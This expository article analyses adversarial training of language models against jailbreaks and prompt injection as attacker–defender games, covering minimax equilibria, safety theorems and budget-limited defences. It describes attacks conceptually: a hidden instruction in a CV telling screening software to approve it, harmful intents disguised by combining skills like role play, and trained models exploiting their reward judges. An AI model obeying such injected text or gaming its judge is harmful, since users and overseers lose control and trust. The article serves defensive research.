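# Computing equilibria of attacker–defender games for adversarial training against prompt attacks

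## What is the game between prompt attackers and a language model?

A large language model is a program that generates text in reply to a prompt, the text it receives. Developers train these models to follow rules, such as refusing to explain how to build a weapon or keeping a customer's records private. Some people write prompts to make a model break its rules, and training models to withstand these attacks has become a research field. Researchers can study this contest by modeling it as a two-player game, in which one side chooses prompts and the other chooses how the model responds, and then working out the best possible play for each side.

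A prompt attack is text that someone writes to make a language model break its rules. In a jailbreak, the text comes from a user who wants an answer that the model ought to refuse. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines this as a direct attack that aims to get around the restrictions on a model's outputs. A prompt injection usually sits in content that the model reads while doing its job, such as a web page or an e-mail. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it. The software gives the model the CV and the recruiter's instructions as one run of text, and the model has no built-in boundary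 between the two. For that reason, David C doubts that anyone will ever prevent prompt injection completely.

The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which developers find attacks that work and train the model further until it resists them. The method began with image classifiers. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), an account of an automated attacker at OpenAI, describes the common version for language models, in which the developer rewards the model for resisting malicious inputs from human testers, other models or real attacks on live products. The paper also points out that any collection of attacks is limited, so a model can learn the patterns in it and still fail against an attacker who adapts. The game is an attempt to find something better to train against than a fixed list of attacks.

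### Players and payoff

The attacker's options are prompts. The defender is the language model and any filter around it, and its options are the versions of that system the developer could deploy. Game theorists call each option a pure strategy. For a defence $d$ and an attack $a$, let $M(d,a)$ be the probability that $a$ succeeds against $d$. The same prompt can fail on one attempt and work on the next because models usually sample their answers at random. The attacker's payoff is $M(d,a)$ and the defender's is $-M(d,a)$, so the game is zero-sum.

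Other papers use slightly different payoffs. In *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025), the attacker scores 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise, and the defender scores −1 or 0. The attacker's average score over many plays is again the success probability. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a reward model grades each pair of prompt and response between −1 and 1. The defender maximises this grade and the attacker minimises it, so the signs are reversed but the structure is the same.

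A model that refuses every request is useless, but it gets the best possible score under the payoff $M$ because every attack against it has a success probability of zero. Liu and colleagues deal with this by mixing harmless requests into the game and letting the attacker win whenever the defender refuses one. Wallace and colleagues check whether the attack worked and whether the defender finished its original task. They call the resulting rewards "typically asymmetric", so their training is not strictly a zero-sum game. If $M$ alone is the payoff, the list of defences must be limited to systems that still answer ordinary requests.

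Published attack success rates may not be comparable to $M$, which is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Wallace and colleagues report the share of test cases in which at least one attack succeeds, which can be much larger. For example, a prompt with a 0.2 chance of success per attempt succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts about 89% of the time.

### A game with two defences and two attacks

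Suppose the developer has two defences, A and B, and the attacker has two attacks, X and Y. The table gives the probability that each attack succeeds against each defence.

| | Attack X | Attack Y |
|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 0.6 | 0 |
| Defence B | 0 | 0.3 |

An attacker who knows that the defender has deployed A will use X and succeed with probability 0.6. If the defender deploys B instead, the attacker will use Y and succeed with probability 0.3. B is therefore the best pure defence, with a worst case of 0.3. But no pair of pure strategies is stable. If the attacker settles on Y, the defender prefers A. The attacker then switches to X, the defender switches to B, and the attacker returns to Y.

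Now let the defender pick at random for each attempt, using A with probability $p$ and B with probability $1-p$. Such a probability distribution over options is a mixed strategy. Attack X then succeeds with probability $0.6p$ and attack Y with probability $0.3(1-p)$. The attacker will use whichever is larger, so the defender wants the larger of the two to be as small as possible, and that happens where they are equal:

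$$0.6p = 0.3(1-p), \qquad p = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

Both attacks now succeed with probability 0.2. Mixing in the weaker defence a third of the time has cut the worst-case success probability from 0.3 to 0.2, even though neither defence has improved.

The attacker can do the same calculation. If it sends X with probability $q$ and Y with probability $1-q$, it succeeds with probability $0.6q$ against A and $0.3(1-q)$ against B. These are equal at $q = 1/3$, where both are 0.2. The attacker sends the more powerful attack less often because a defender who expects X will move towards B, against which X never succeeds. The defender can hold the attacker to 0.2 and the attacker can guarantee 0.2, so neither can do better against good play.

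### The minimax theorem and the duality gap

That the two calculations meet at one number is no accident of the example. Write $x$ for a mixed strategy of the defender and $y$ for one of the attacker. The probability of a successful attack is then

$$M(x,y) = \sum_{d}\sum_{a} x_d\, M(d,a)\, y_a .$$

John von Neumann's minimax theorem holds for every zero-sum game in which both players have finitely many options and may randomise:

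$$\min_x \max_y M(x,y) \;=\; \max_y \min_x M(x,y) \;=\; v .$$

On the left the defender commits first and the attacker replies; on the right the attacker commits first. The common number $v$ is the value of the game, 0.2 in the example. Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, gives a short proof. It begins with the player who moves second. That player needs only a best response, the option that does best against the opponent's strategy, and some pure strategy is always a best response, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. The defender's problem of moving first therefore reduces to a linear program, an optimisation problem in which everything is linear:

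$$\text{minimise } w \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_d x_d\, M(d,a) \le w \ \text{ for every attack } a,$$

where $x$ ranges over probability distributions. The attacker's problem is a second linear program, with one constraint for every defence. The two programs are duals of each other, and the theory of linear programming guarantees that dual programs have the same optimum.

In a zero-sum game, a pair of strategies solves both programs exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by switching alone. All equilibria of such a game give the same payoff. Roughgarden points out that general two-player games can have several equilibria with different payoffs, and that there is strong evidence that no fast algorithm finds even one.

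In a large game an algorithm will usually stop short of the exact equilibrium, so it needs a measure of how far off it is. The standard one is the duality gap:

$$\mathrm{gap}(x,y) = \max_{a} M(x,a) - \min_{d} M(d,y).$$

The first term is the success rate of the best attack against the defender's current strategy. The second is the success rate of the attacker's current strategy against the defender's best response. The gap between them is never negative, and it is zero exactly at an equilibrium. It equals the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response.

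When both players in the small game mix half and half, the attack succeeds with probability 0.225. The attacker could raise this to 0.3 by always playing attack X, and the defender could lower it to 0.15 by always playing defence B, so each could gain 0.075 and the gap is 0.15. This pair of strategies is an approximate equilibrium, called an ε-equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating. Here ε is 0.075. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (Markakis and Santorinaios, 2026) defines ε-equilibria for payoffs between 0 and 1, which suits probabilities, and notes that any pair with a gap of at most ε is an ε-equilibrium. *A Direct Second-Order Method for Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) notes that an ε-equilibrium can have a gap of up to 2ε, which is exactly the gap of the half-and-half pair.

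A developer cares most about the defence's worst case, and ε can understate how far that is above the value of the game. The half-and-half defender has a worst case of 0.3 against a value of 0.2, and this excess of 0.1 is larger than ε. The gap is never smaller than the excess, because it is the sum of the defender's excess over the value and the attacker's shortfall below it (0.1 and 0.05 in this case).

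### How many prompts there are

Linear programs are easy by the standards of computer science. The time to solve one grows only polynomially with its size, and for a game that means the size of the payoff table. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is an ordinary size. The number of prompts of exactly 20 tokens is then

$$50{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{94}.$$

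At a billion entries a second, completing the row for a single defence would take more than $10^{77}$ years. Twenty tokens is about one sentence, and each further token multiplies the number of entries by 50,000. Each entry is also a probability, and estimating it takes repeated runs of the model.

The defender has still more options. Even if it could only answer or refuse, it would have to choose one for every prompt, so there would be $2^{10^{94}}$ possible rules.

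Most of those token strings are gibberish, and many of the rest are near-copies of one another, so the count overstates the number of attacks that matter. But nobody can list the ones that matter in advance. David C makes a related point about filters that block known phrases, which fail because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. A limit on prompt length makes the game finite, so the theorem still guarantees an equilibrium. Nobody can write down the table, however, which is why there is interest in methods that try to do without it, such as fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly best-responds to the average of the opponent's past moves.

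### Who moves first

The attacker of a deployed language model moves second, an advantage neither player has in rock-paper-scissors, where both move at the same time. The developer settles the weights and filters and releases the system before the attacker begins to search, and the attacker can often test drafts on that same model. Wallace and colleagues build this into their training by letting the attacker query the defender a limited number of times before submitting a final attack.

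Game theorists call this arrangement a Stackelberg game, or leader–follower game. The leader commits to a strategy, anticipating that the follower will observe it and pick a best response. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (2022) models adversarial training this way, with a leader who minimises the payoff and a follower who maximises it. An equilibrium exists in that game if the strategy sets are compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and the payoff is continuous. In the defend–attack model in *Adversarial Machine Learning: Bayesian Perspectives* (2020), the defender also moves first, and the attacker has full information about the defender's choice.

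With pure strategies, moving first is a large disadvantage. A defender who must commit to A or B can limit the attacker's success probability to 0.3 at best. If the attacker had to commit to X or Y instead, the defender would choose the defence that never fails against that attack, and the success probability would be 0. If the leader can commit to a probability distribution over its options, the minimax theorem implies that the order of play doesn't matter. The success probability is then 0.2 whether the defender moves first, the attacker moves first, or both move simultaneously.

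This equality depends on the attacker knowing the distribution but not the result of the draw, so the developer has to make a new draw for each attempt. Suppose the developer instead draws once between A and B, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and serves the selected model to everybody. The attacker may be able to identify the model with a few queries, and would then use X against A and Y against B. The expected success probability would be $\tfrac13 \times 0.6 + \tfrac23 \times 0.3 = 0.4$, which is worse for the developer than always deploying B.

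Within a single exchange, the prompt arrives first and the model answers after reading it, which is how Liu and colleagues set up each round of their game. This order is consistent with the developer's commitment, because the developer commits to a rule that fixes a response, or a distribution over responses, for every prompt that might arrive. If the system could recognise X and Y, the developer could send X to defence B and Y to defence A, and neither attack would ever work. The combined system would be a third defence with a row of zeros, and the value of the game would fall from 0.2 to 0. The value of 0.2 therefore applies to a developer who has only A and B and must choose between them without recognising the attack. A developer who could set the response to each prompt separately would not need to mix. Training does not allow this, because one set of weights has to handle every prompt,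 and a change that stops one attack can alter the response to others.

The order can matter again when the game is not zero-sum, for instance because attackers pay for their queries or care more about some targets than others. The problem is milder in security games, a well-studied family of such games between a defender and an attacker. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) reports that in the security games it covers, equilibrium strategies coincide with minimax strategies even though the games are generally not zero-sum. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) describes the mixed strategies a defender would commit to in these games as, in a sense, a refinement of the equilibrium ones. Those results depend on the special structure of security games, and extending them to prompts would require a separate argument.

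Authors disagree on who leads. In *The Game-Theoretic Symbiosis of Trust and AI in Networked Systems* (2024), the adversary moves first by crafting adversarial examples, and the defender follows by updating the model. This order is backwards for a deployed system, but it fits one round of adversarial training, in which the developer sees the attacks and then retrains. The small game illustrates how much the order matters. A developer who retrains against X arrives at B and measures an attack success rate of zero when testing B against X. After release, the attacker switches to Y and succeeds with probability 0.3.

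## If the game were solved exactly, would the model be safe?

The developer in the last example retrained against one attack and lost to another. An exact equilibrium does not have this weakness, because the attacker cannot gain by switching to any other attack. Liu and colleagues build a safety guarantee on this property. They assume that their reward model gives an unsafe response −1 and a safe one 0 or more. A refusal scores exactly 0, since it is safe but of low quality. Under their Theorem 1, if the two players are at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to any prompt has a reward of at least 0 and is therefore safe. The theorem does not show that training ever reaches an equilibrium.

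### Why the option to refuse is enough

Let $R(d,a)$ be the average reward of defence $d$ on prompt $a$. The defender wants it high and the attacker wants it low. Let $d^*$ and $y^*$ be their equilibrium strategies. For any prompt $a$,

$$R(d^*,a)\;\ge\;R(d^*,y^*)\;\ge\;R(\text{refuse},y^*)\;\ge\;0,$$

where "refuse" is the defence that declines every request. The first inequality holds because the attacker could abandon $y^*$ and send $a$ every time. At an equilibrium this cannot help the attacker, so the defender does at least as well on $a$ as it does against $y^*$. The second holds because the defender could abandon $d^*$ and refuse everything, which cannot help the defender either. The last is the assumption about refusals. Liu and colleagues phrase the argument as a proof by contradiction, but these are its steps.

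The theorem requires only that the attacker could send $a$, even if it never does, so it can cover $10^{94}$ prompts without a list of them.

The argument applies not only to refusal but to any available defence: the equilibrium defence does at least as well on its worst prompt as the other defence does on its own worst prompt. The guarantee is only as good as the developer's best fallback. Every developer can fall back on refusing everything, which is perfectly safe, so the equilibrium defence is safe as well.

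A model that refuses every request is useless, but it also meets the guarantee and can even be part of an exact solution to the game. Suppose some prompt asks for something so plainly forbidden that no response scores above 0. If the attacker sends only that prompt and the model refuses everything, the reward is 0. The attacker cannot lower it by sending other prompts, and the defender cannot raise it because no response to that prompt scores higher than a refusal. The two strategies are therefore an equilibrium.

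### How refusals score in practice

Liu and colleagues do not score refusals at 0 when they train. Their game reward adds two parts. The defender gets $+H$ for a harmless response and $-H$ for a harmful one. It also gets $+F$ for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and $-F$ for the opposite. The totals are:

| | Refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | $H+F$ | $H-F$ | $-H-F$ |
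| Harmless request | $H-F$ | $H+F$ | $-H+F$ |

The proof holds if $H$ is larger than $F$, because every harmless response then scores above zero and every harmful one below. If $F$ is larger, the proof fails in two places. First, always refusing no longer guarantees a score of zero, because refusing a harmless request now scores below zero. Second, a harmful answer to a harmless request scores above zero, so it would count as safe under the theorem. A developer who wants to discourage needless refusals has a reason to raise $F$, and can make it larger than $H$ without noticing.

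The training reward also contains terms for keeping to a required format and, for the attacker, for preserving the meaning of the original request. These terms are not zero-sum. Liu and colleagues propose treating them as limits on which strategies the players may use, including a rule that the defender must not refuse harmless requests. They write that Theorem 1 then applies "verbatim", but its proof needs the option to refuse everything, which this rule removes. One can repair the proof by substituting an ideal defence that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones safely. By the table, that defence scores $H+F$ on every prompt, so the equilibrium defence must do so too, which means the model is both safe and helpful everywhere. This conclusion is much better than the original, but it requires the developer to assume that the ideal defence is among the available options, when the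 purpose of the training was to build that defence.

The attacker's side has a similar difficulty. Liu and colleagues require the attacker to still be able to produce harmless prompts, but the proof uses an attacker who always sends the same prompt. If this requirement excludes such an attacker, the proof only bounds the average reward over the mixtures of prompts that are still allowed.

### Who judges, and which prompts count

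In Theorem 1, "safe" means that the reward model gives a score of at least 0. A reward model makes mistakes, and at an exact equilibrium the defender would exploit them, because it gains from any harmful response that the reward model overrates. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, saw signs of this in their AdvGame system. Their usual judge is a language model that compares two responses. When they switched to a judge that scores one response at a time, the rewards during training looked better, but the share of adversarial HarmBench prompts that produced a harmful response rose from 4.7% to 14.1%. They suspect that the models had learned to exploit the judge. Liu and colleagues report that their safety gains persist under judges not used in training, which is reassuring about the amount of training they did, but solving the game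 exactly would mean optimising far harder against the judge.

Even a good judge can make mistakes when it lacks information. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, point out that a harmless-looking answer can still help someone with a harmful aim, and that a judge needs to know the aim to see this. A reward that depends only on the prompt and the response cannot account for the aim. Even when they told three language models the aim and asked them to rate how far a response would serve it, the best model agreed with human experts 89% of the time.

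The proof also needs an attacker who can send any prompt. If the attacker can reach only some prompts, the first inequality, and therefore the guarantee, holds only for those. In AdvGame, a penalty keeps the attacker close to ordinary readable text, and Paulus and colleagues say they target natural-language attacks and leave unreadable strings to other filters. Against their defended version of the Qwen model, two methods that write readable attacks succeeded on 7.2% and 10.0% of HarmBench test cases, while a method that searches for unreadable strings, with access to the model's weights, succeeded on 25.3%.

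### From average safety to every response

Because models sample their responses, $R$ is an average, and an average of zero or more can hide harmful responses. Under the rewards that the theorem assumes, the best answer to some questions scores 1 and a harmful answer scores −1. A model that gives each half the time averages 0 on such a question, which is enough to satisfy Theorem 1. This can happen at an equilibrium if the attacker always sends the plainly forbidden request instead. The attacker gains nothing by switching to the question, and the defender has no reason to improve its answer because the attacker never sends the question.

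Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, make this objection and offer a theorem that covers each response the model might sample. They use a stricter kind of equilibrium, called subgame-perfect, which has two conditions:

- for every prompt, including those the attacker never sends, the defender's response is the best available;
- the attacker's choice of prompts is the best available, given how the defender responds.

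They assume that every prompt has a safe reply, such as a refusal, that scores at least 0. They show that at a subgame-perfect equilibrium, every response the model has any chance of giving scores at least 0.

The proof considers one prompt at a time. Let $m$ be the highest score any response to that prompt can get. (If there are infinitely many responses, a technical condition ensures that a highest score exists.) A defender can average $m$ by always giving a top-scoring response, so a defender who responds as well as possible must average $m$. An average equals the maximum only if every response with positive probability scores the maximum, so this defender gives only top-scoring responses. The safe reply scores at least 0, so $m$ is at least 0 too.

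The proof uses only the first condition, so it would work equally well if the attacker had some other goal or did not exist. The result follows from defining the defender as optimal at every prompt, because a system that always picks the highest-scoring response never picks one that scores below a refusal. Wen and colleagues correctly call their guarantee stronger than that of Liu and colleagues, but the extra strength comes from this definition.

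The stricter definition excludes some bad equilibria. For example, a model that refuses everything fails it if even one prompt has an answer that scores higher than a refusal. The definition makes less difference with the scores in the table above, because the best response to every prompt scores the same $H+F$. If the ideal defence is available, the model already gives the best response to every prompt in any ordinary Nash equilibrium.

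Wen and colleagues acknowledge that computing an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium is generally intractable for language models. Instead, they train the attacker and the defender in turns, so the defender practises on prompts that the current attacker writes. This leaves the defender far from optimal at every prompt, so the attacker is useful for finding prompts on which the defender still does badly.

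### Must the attacker's gain be the defender's loss?

Paulus and colleagues think that a zero-sum game is the wrong model for safety training. Their defender should comply with harmless requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe information on a related subject. If the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, the attacker wins whenever it makes the model produce gibberish, since gibberish is neither compliance nor a good deflection. They argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy, that training will not come close to the equilibrium, and that the resulting defender will not be robust.

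They swap the goals instead. They reward the attacker for getting the model to comply when the original request is harmful, and to deflect when it is harmless. The attacker therefore tries to make the model mistake one kind of request for the other, and gibberish doesn't help with either goal. The attacker also loses if its rewritten prompt doesn't keep the meaning of the original request.

This objection is good against a reward that mixes safety with quality, but weaker against the attack success probability $M$, which counts gibberish as a failed attack. A game based on $M$ can stay zero-sum, but the developer must then rule out useless defences some other way. Whether gibberish is a failed attack also depends on what the attacker wants. If hidden text in a message makes an e-mail assistant produce nonsense, its owner would probably call the attack successful because the assistant has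 stopped working.

The experiments do not show how much the payoffs matter. The version of AdvGame closest to Liu and colleagues' system differs from it mainly in having the new payoffs and in using separate models for the attacker and the defender. Its better safety scores could come from either change.

The first inequality in the proof of Theorem 1 relies on the zero-sum assumption that the attacker's interests are exactly opposed to the defender's. Without this assumption, the equilibrium defence still holds up against an attacker with the assumed goals, but an attacker with other goals may do more damage. The theorem of Wen and colleagues still holds because it does not depend on the attacker's goals.

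### The equilibrium of AdvGame

AdvGame does have a unique equilibrium, under one idealisation. Each player pays a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before training, and a number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The idealisation is that the defender can set its response to each prompt independently, as if it were filling in an enormous table. Paulus and colleagues observe that the defender's problem then splits into a separate problem for each prompt and no longer depends on the attacker. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid a)$ is the probability that the reference model gives response $b$ to prompt $a$, and $r(a,b)$ is the reward for that response, the standard solution to each of these problems is

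$$\pi^*(b\mid a)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid a)\,e^{r(a,b)/\beta}}{Z(a)},$$

where $Z(a)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The attacker's problem has a unique solution too, once the defender's responses are fixed.

Even this exact equilibrium leaves some risk. The exponential is never zero, so any harmful response that the reference model could give keeps a positive probability. Suppose the reference model answers a certain prompt harmfully 90% of the time and refuses it 10% of the time, and the refusal's reward is higher by 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Paulus and colleagues use, the odds of a harmful response fall from 9 to $9e^{-10}$, a probability of about 0.0004. An attacker who sends the prompt a thousand times would still have about a one-in-three chance of getting at least one harmful response. The rewards in this example are invented, but any such penalty has this effect.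 Liu and colleagues use a similar penalty in training, but their theorem leaves it out.

### Why shared weights bring the game back

A developer who had such a table would hardly need game theory. But a real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so the developer has to accept worse responses to some prompts in exchange for better responses to others. How good that trade is depends on which prompts the attacker will send.

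The same trade-off can arise for a tabular defender. In AdvGame, the reward depends on whether the original request was harmful, but the defender sees only the rewritten text. Paulus and colleagues write the optimal defence as if it could depend on the original request. If a harmful and a harmless request can be rewritten as exactly the same text, the best response to that text depends on how often the attacker uses it for each purpose, so the defender's problem is no longer independent of the attacker.

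In both cases the defender has to treat two requests alike. A small example shows what this does to the guarantees. Take the scores from the earlier table with $H=1$ and $F=0.5$, and suppose that the model cannot tell a certain harmful request from a harmless one. It can answer both or refuse both, and its rewards are:

| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Answer both | −1.5 | 1.5 |
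| Refuse both | 1.5 | 0.5 |

If the model answers with probability $q$, its average reward is $1.5-3q$ on the harmful request and $0.5+q$ on the harmless one. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at $q=\tfrac14$, where both are 0.75. The attacker's best mixture is to send the harmful request a quarter of the time.

This is an exact equilibrium. The model could refuse everything and never score below zero, and its average reward is positive on both requests, as Theorem 1 requires. Yet it answers the harmful request one time in four. The theorem of Wen and colleagues does not help, because their kind of equilibrium does not exist here. Answering is best for one request and refusing for the other, and no available defence is best on both.

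Solving the game exactly therefore gives the developer the best worst-case outcome that the available defences allow. How safe that outcome is depends on the defences. Theorem 1 doesn't show this dependence because it assumes the model can refuse everything.

### A defender with a limited budget

Wu and colleagues try to calculate how much a limited defender loses. In their game the attacker starts with an intent, the thing it wants from the model. Intent $i$ comes up with probability $p(i)$. The attacker then disguises the intent with a combination of $k$ skills, a skill being a way of presenting a request, such as role play. With $|S|$ skills to choose from, the number of combinations is

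$$N=|S^{(k)}|=\binom{|S|}{k}.$$

The defender has a total budget $c$ to divide among all pairs of intent and combination. If it spends $r_{i,s}$ on a pair, it stops that attack with probability $r_{i,s}$, so one unit gives complete protection against one pair. The attacker knows how the defender has divided the budget and picks the least protected combination for each intent. Its success probability is

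$$1-\sum_i p(i)\,\min_s r_{i,s}.$$

Suppose the defender spends $b_i$ in total on intent $i$. Only the least protected combination counts, so spending more on some combinations than on others is a waste. The best division is an equal one, which gives each combination $b_i/N$. The probability of stopping an attack is then $\sum_i p(i)\,b_i/N$. Each unit of budget adds $p(i)/N$ to this sum, so the defender should spend everything on the most likely intent. The value of the game is

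$$J^*=1-\frac{c}{N}\,\max_i p(i).$$

This assumes that $c$ is at most $N$, since protection cannot exceed 1. The attacker can guarantee the same value by choosing among the combinations uniformly at random. A unit of budget spent anywhere on intent $i$ then stops an attack with probability $p(i)/N$, which is at most $\max_i p(i)/N$.

With 20 skills, a budget of 10 and a most likely intent that comes up half the time, the values are:

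| Skills combined | Combinations | Attack success at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 190 | 0.974 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 0.996 |

When attacks use one skill, the defender stops half of those with the most likely intent and none of the others. When they combine three, it would need a budget of 570 to do equally well. The conference version, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills*, states that attackers can often create far more combinations than defenders can monitor. The attacker does best when all intents are equally likely, because the defender then has no likelier intent to concentrate on. With ten equally likely intents, attacks that use a single skill would succeed 95% of the time.

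*Concealment of Intent* (Wu, Umrawal and Varshney, 2025) analyzes an earlier version of the game. Its formula for the game's value has the sum of the squares $p(i)^2$ where the later formula has $\max p(i)$, because it divides the defender's budget among intents in proportion to their probabilities. This division is not optimal. If three intents have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the squares add up to 0.38, and the attacker's success rate with one skill is 0.81. Spending the whole budget on the first intent lowers that rate to 0.75. The two formulas agree when all intents are equally likely.

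Wu and colleagues also simulate the later game with a defender that adjusts its spending step by step, and the attacker's success settles at the predicted value. This confirms the algebra but cannot test the assumptions behind it. They also ran a version of the attack on GPT-3.5, a 2023 OpenAI model, with a filter protecting it. The share of attempts that got past the filter with a helpful answer rose from 0.20 with two skills available to 0.45 with ten, and to 0.50 when each attempt combined two of the ten. The increase is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is weak support for the formula because an attacker with more options would do better under almost any theory.

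### The assumptions behind the budget

The value of 0.996 treats every attack that gets past the defender as a complete success, but an intent disguised with three skills may produce an answer that is hard to use. In a more realistic version of the game, Wu and colleagues let usefulness decline as the number of skills grows and show that the attacker then has a best number of skills. If each skill reduced the answer's usefulness by 10%, the three values in the table would become 0.675, 0.789 and 0.726, and two skills would be best.

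It is also unclear what the budget measures. A filter that blocks everything follows the simplest possible rule but needs one unit for every pair, the largest possible budget, so the budget can't just measure the filter's size or complexity. It makes more sense as a limit on how many harmless requests the defender may block, and Wu and colleagues list the trade-off between safety and usefulness among the things it represents.

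The formula depends most heavily on the assumption that protection against one combination of skills gives no protection against any other. Suppose instead that each unit spent on one combination also provides $\tau$ units of protection against every other combination for the same intent. If the defender spends its whole budget evenly on the most likely intent, each combination gets protection of

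$$c\left(\tau+\frac{1-\tau}{N}\right).$$

As the number of combinations grows, this approaches $c\tau$ instead of zero. With $\tau=0.05$, attacks that combine three skills succeed with probability 0.746, compared with 0.996 without carry-over. Combining skills still helps the attacker, since attacks with a single skill now succeed with probability 0.51. But adding more combinations can't raise the attacker's success probability above 0.75, whereas without carry-over it approaches 1.

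There is surely some carry-over. After Wen and colleagues trained a defender against a single learned attacker, all five other attack methods they tried succeeded less often. A filter that reads the model's responses should also carry over well, because a plainly harmful answer looks much the same whatever the prompt looked like. A disguised prompt gets past such a filter only if the answer is disguised too. Wu and colleagues describe the case without carry-over as conservative, and it is reasonable to read 0.996 as a worst case.

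Their more realistic version does include carry-over, with a limit on the total protection each combination can receive from spending on itself and on the others. As written, this limit does not rule out "defend once, cover everything" outcomes, although they say it does. If spending on one combination also fully protects all the others, then every other combination receives one unit from itself and one from that source. The total is two, which satisfies any limit of two or more. The defender could then stop every attack with that intent by spending a single unit there. The mathematics of the game doesn't settle whether such a measure exists for real models, so experiments would have to test it.

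### Misleading the attacker

Since a larger budget achieves so little in the basic game, Wu and colleagues propose a defence based on deception. An attacker has to test the system to find its weak points, so the defender could accept some malicious requests and give harmless, uninformative answers to make a well-protected combination look weak. If the attacker then uses only that combination for a given intent, the defender can stop every attack with that intent by putting one unit of budget there. With a budget of 10 and at most ten intents, the attacker's success falls to zero, however many combinations there are.

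Wu and colleagues prove that this is the best use of the budget if the attacker believes what the defender shows it. In their experiments, they forced the attacker to use the combinations that each model already defended against best. The share of attempts that got past the filter and received a helpful answer fell by 40% to 71% on four models. Since no model actually deceived anyone, these figures estimate how much a successful deception would help, but not how often one would succeed.

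The outcome that Wu and colleagues call an equilibrium is not one in the sense of the minimax theorem, where neither player can gain by switching. The attacker could gain a great deal by switching, and its false belief is the only reason it doesn't. How long it holds that belief depends on whether it can check the answers. An attacker who asks for a working program can run it and see that it fails, but one who asks for information that is hard to verify may stay fooled for longer. Once the attacker realizes it was fooled, it can switch to any other combination, and the defender has allocated nothing to those. Attacks with a single skill would then succeed every time, compared with 75% of the time if the defender had spread its budget evenly over the most likely intent.

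## How fast does fictitious play reach an equilibrium?

A developer who always trains against the latest attack never reaches an equilibrium in the game with defences A and B and attacks X and Y, where X succeeds only against A (with probability 0.6) and Y only against B (with probability 0.3). In this process, known as alternating best response, each side keeps switching to beat the other's last move, so play cycles forever. Averaging each side's moves over the cycle does not give an equilibrium either, because the averages are the half-and-half strategies, whose duality gap stays at 0.15 however long the cycle runs.

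### A classifier that never settles

The small game has no stable pair of pure strategies, but alternating best response can fail even when such a pair exists. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) prove this for a very simple classifier in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*. They treat adversarial training as alternating best response, in which the attacker finds the worst change to the data for the current model, the developer fits a new model to the changed data, and the two steps repeat.

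Their classifier sorts items into two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, using the sign of a weighted sum of each item's numerical features. Given the label, the features are independent and feature $i$ has mean $y\mu_i$, so a feature with a positive $\mu_i$ tends to agree with the label. The attacker may shift every feature by up to $\varepsilon$. A feature is non-robust if $|\mu_i|\le\varepsilon$, because the attacker can then cancel its mean or reverse its sign.

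Suppose a feature has $\mu_i=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$. If the current model gives this feature a positive weight, the attacker shifts it against the label, and its average in class $+1$ drops from 0.01 to −0.01. The feature is now negatively correlated with the label, so the next model gives it a weight of zero or less. If that weight is negative, the attacker shifts the feature the other way, raising the average to 0.03, and the following model gives it a weight of zero or more. Balcan and colleagues prove that this happens to every non-robust feature in every round.

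The flipping would not matter if the weights faded to zero. Balcan and colleagues show that the weights do not fade, and so the model never converges, if the data have one robust feature and many non-robust ones. Their theorem also assumes that the features have bounded variance, that $\varepsilon$ is more than twice the average of each non-robust feature, and that training penalises large weights strongly enough.

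The game nevertheless has an equilibrium, in which the attacker shifts each non-robust feature by exactly its average. The feature then carries no information about the class, so the best model gives it no weight. The attacker would gain nothing by shifting these features further, since the model ignores them. Every equilibrium has the same model, which relies only on robust features. Alternating best response does not reach this equilibrium because an attacker who always makes the largest damaging shift reverses each non-robust feature's relationship to the class, and the next model learns the reversed relationship.

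*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022), the preprint of the same paper, reports experiments on artificial data. One robust feature agreed with the label 70% of the time, and about 2,000 non-robust features had the averages used above. After alternating best response, the model classified every unaltered test item correctly, but the attacker could change its answer on every item. A second method trained the model directly against a formula for the worst possible shift. That model was right 70% of the time, with or without an attack, which is the highest accuracy the robust feature allows.

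The preprint also tests both methods on images of handwritten zeros and ones, varying the number of training steps per round. With one step per round, the two methods were about equally robust. As the number of steps grew, alternating best response became much less robust, while the other method improved slightly. A more thorough response to the latest attack therefore made the cycling worse. Developers of language models usually train in small steps, so the theorem, which assumes an exact best response in each round, may overstate their problem. However, they cannot use the other method, because nobody has a formula for the worst prompt.

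### Playing against the average

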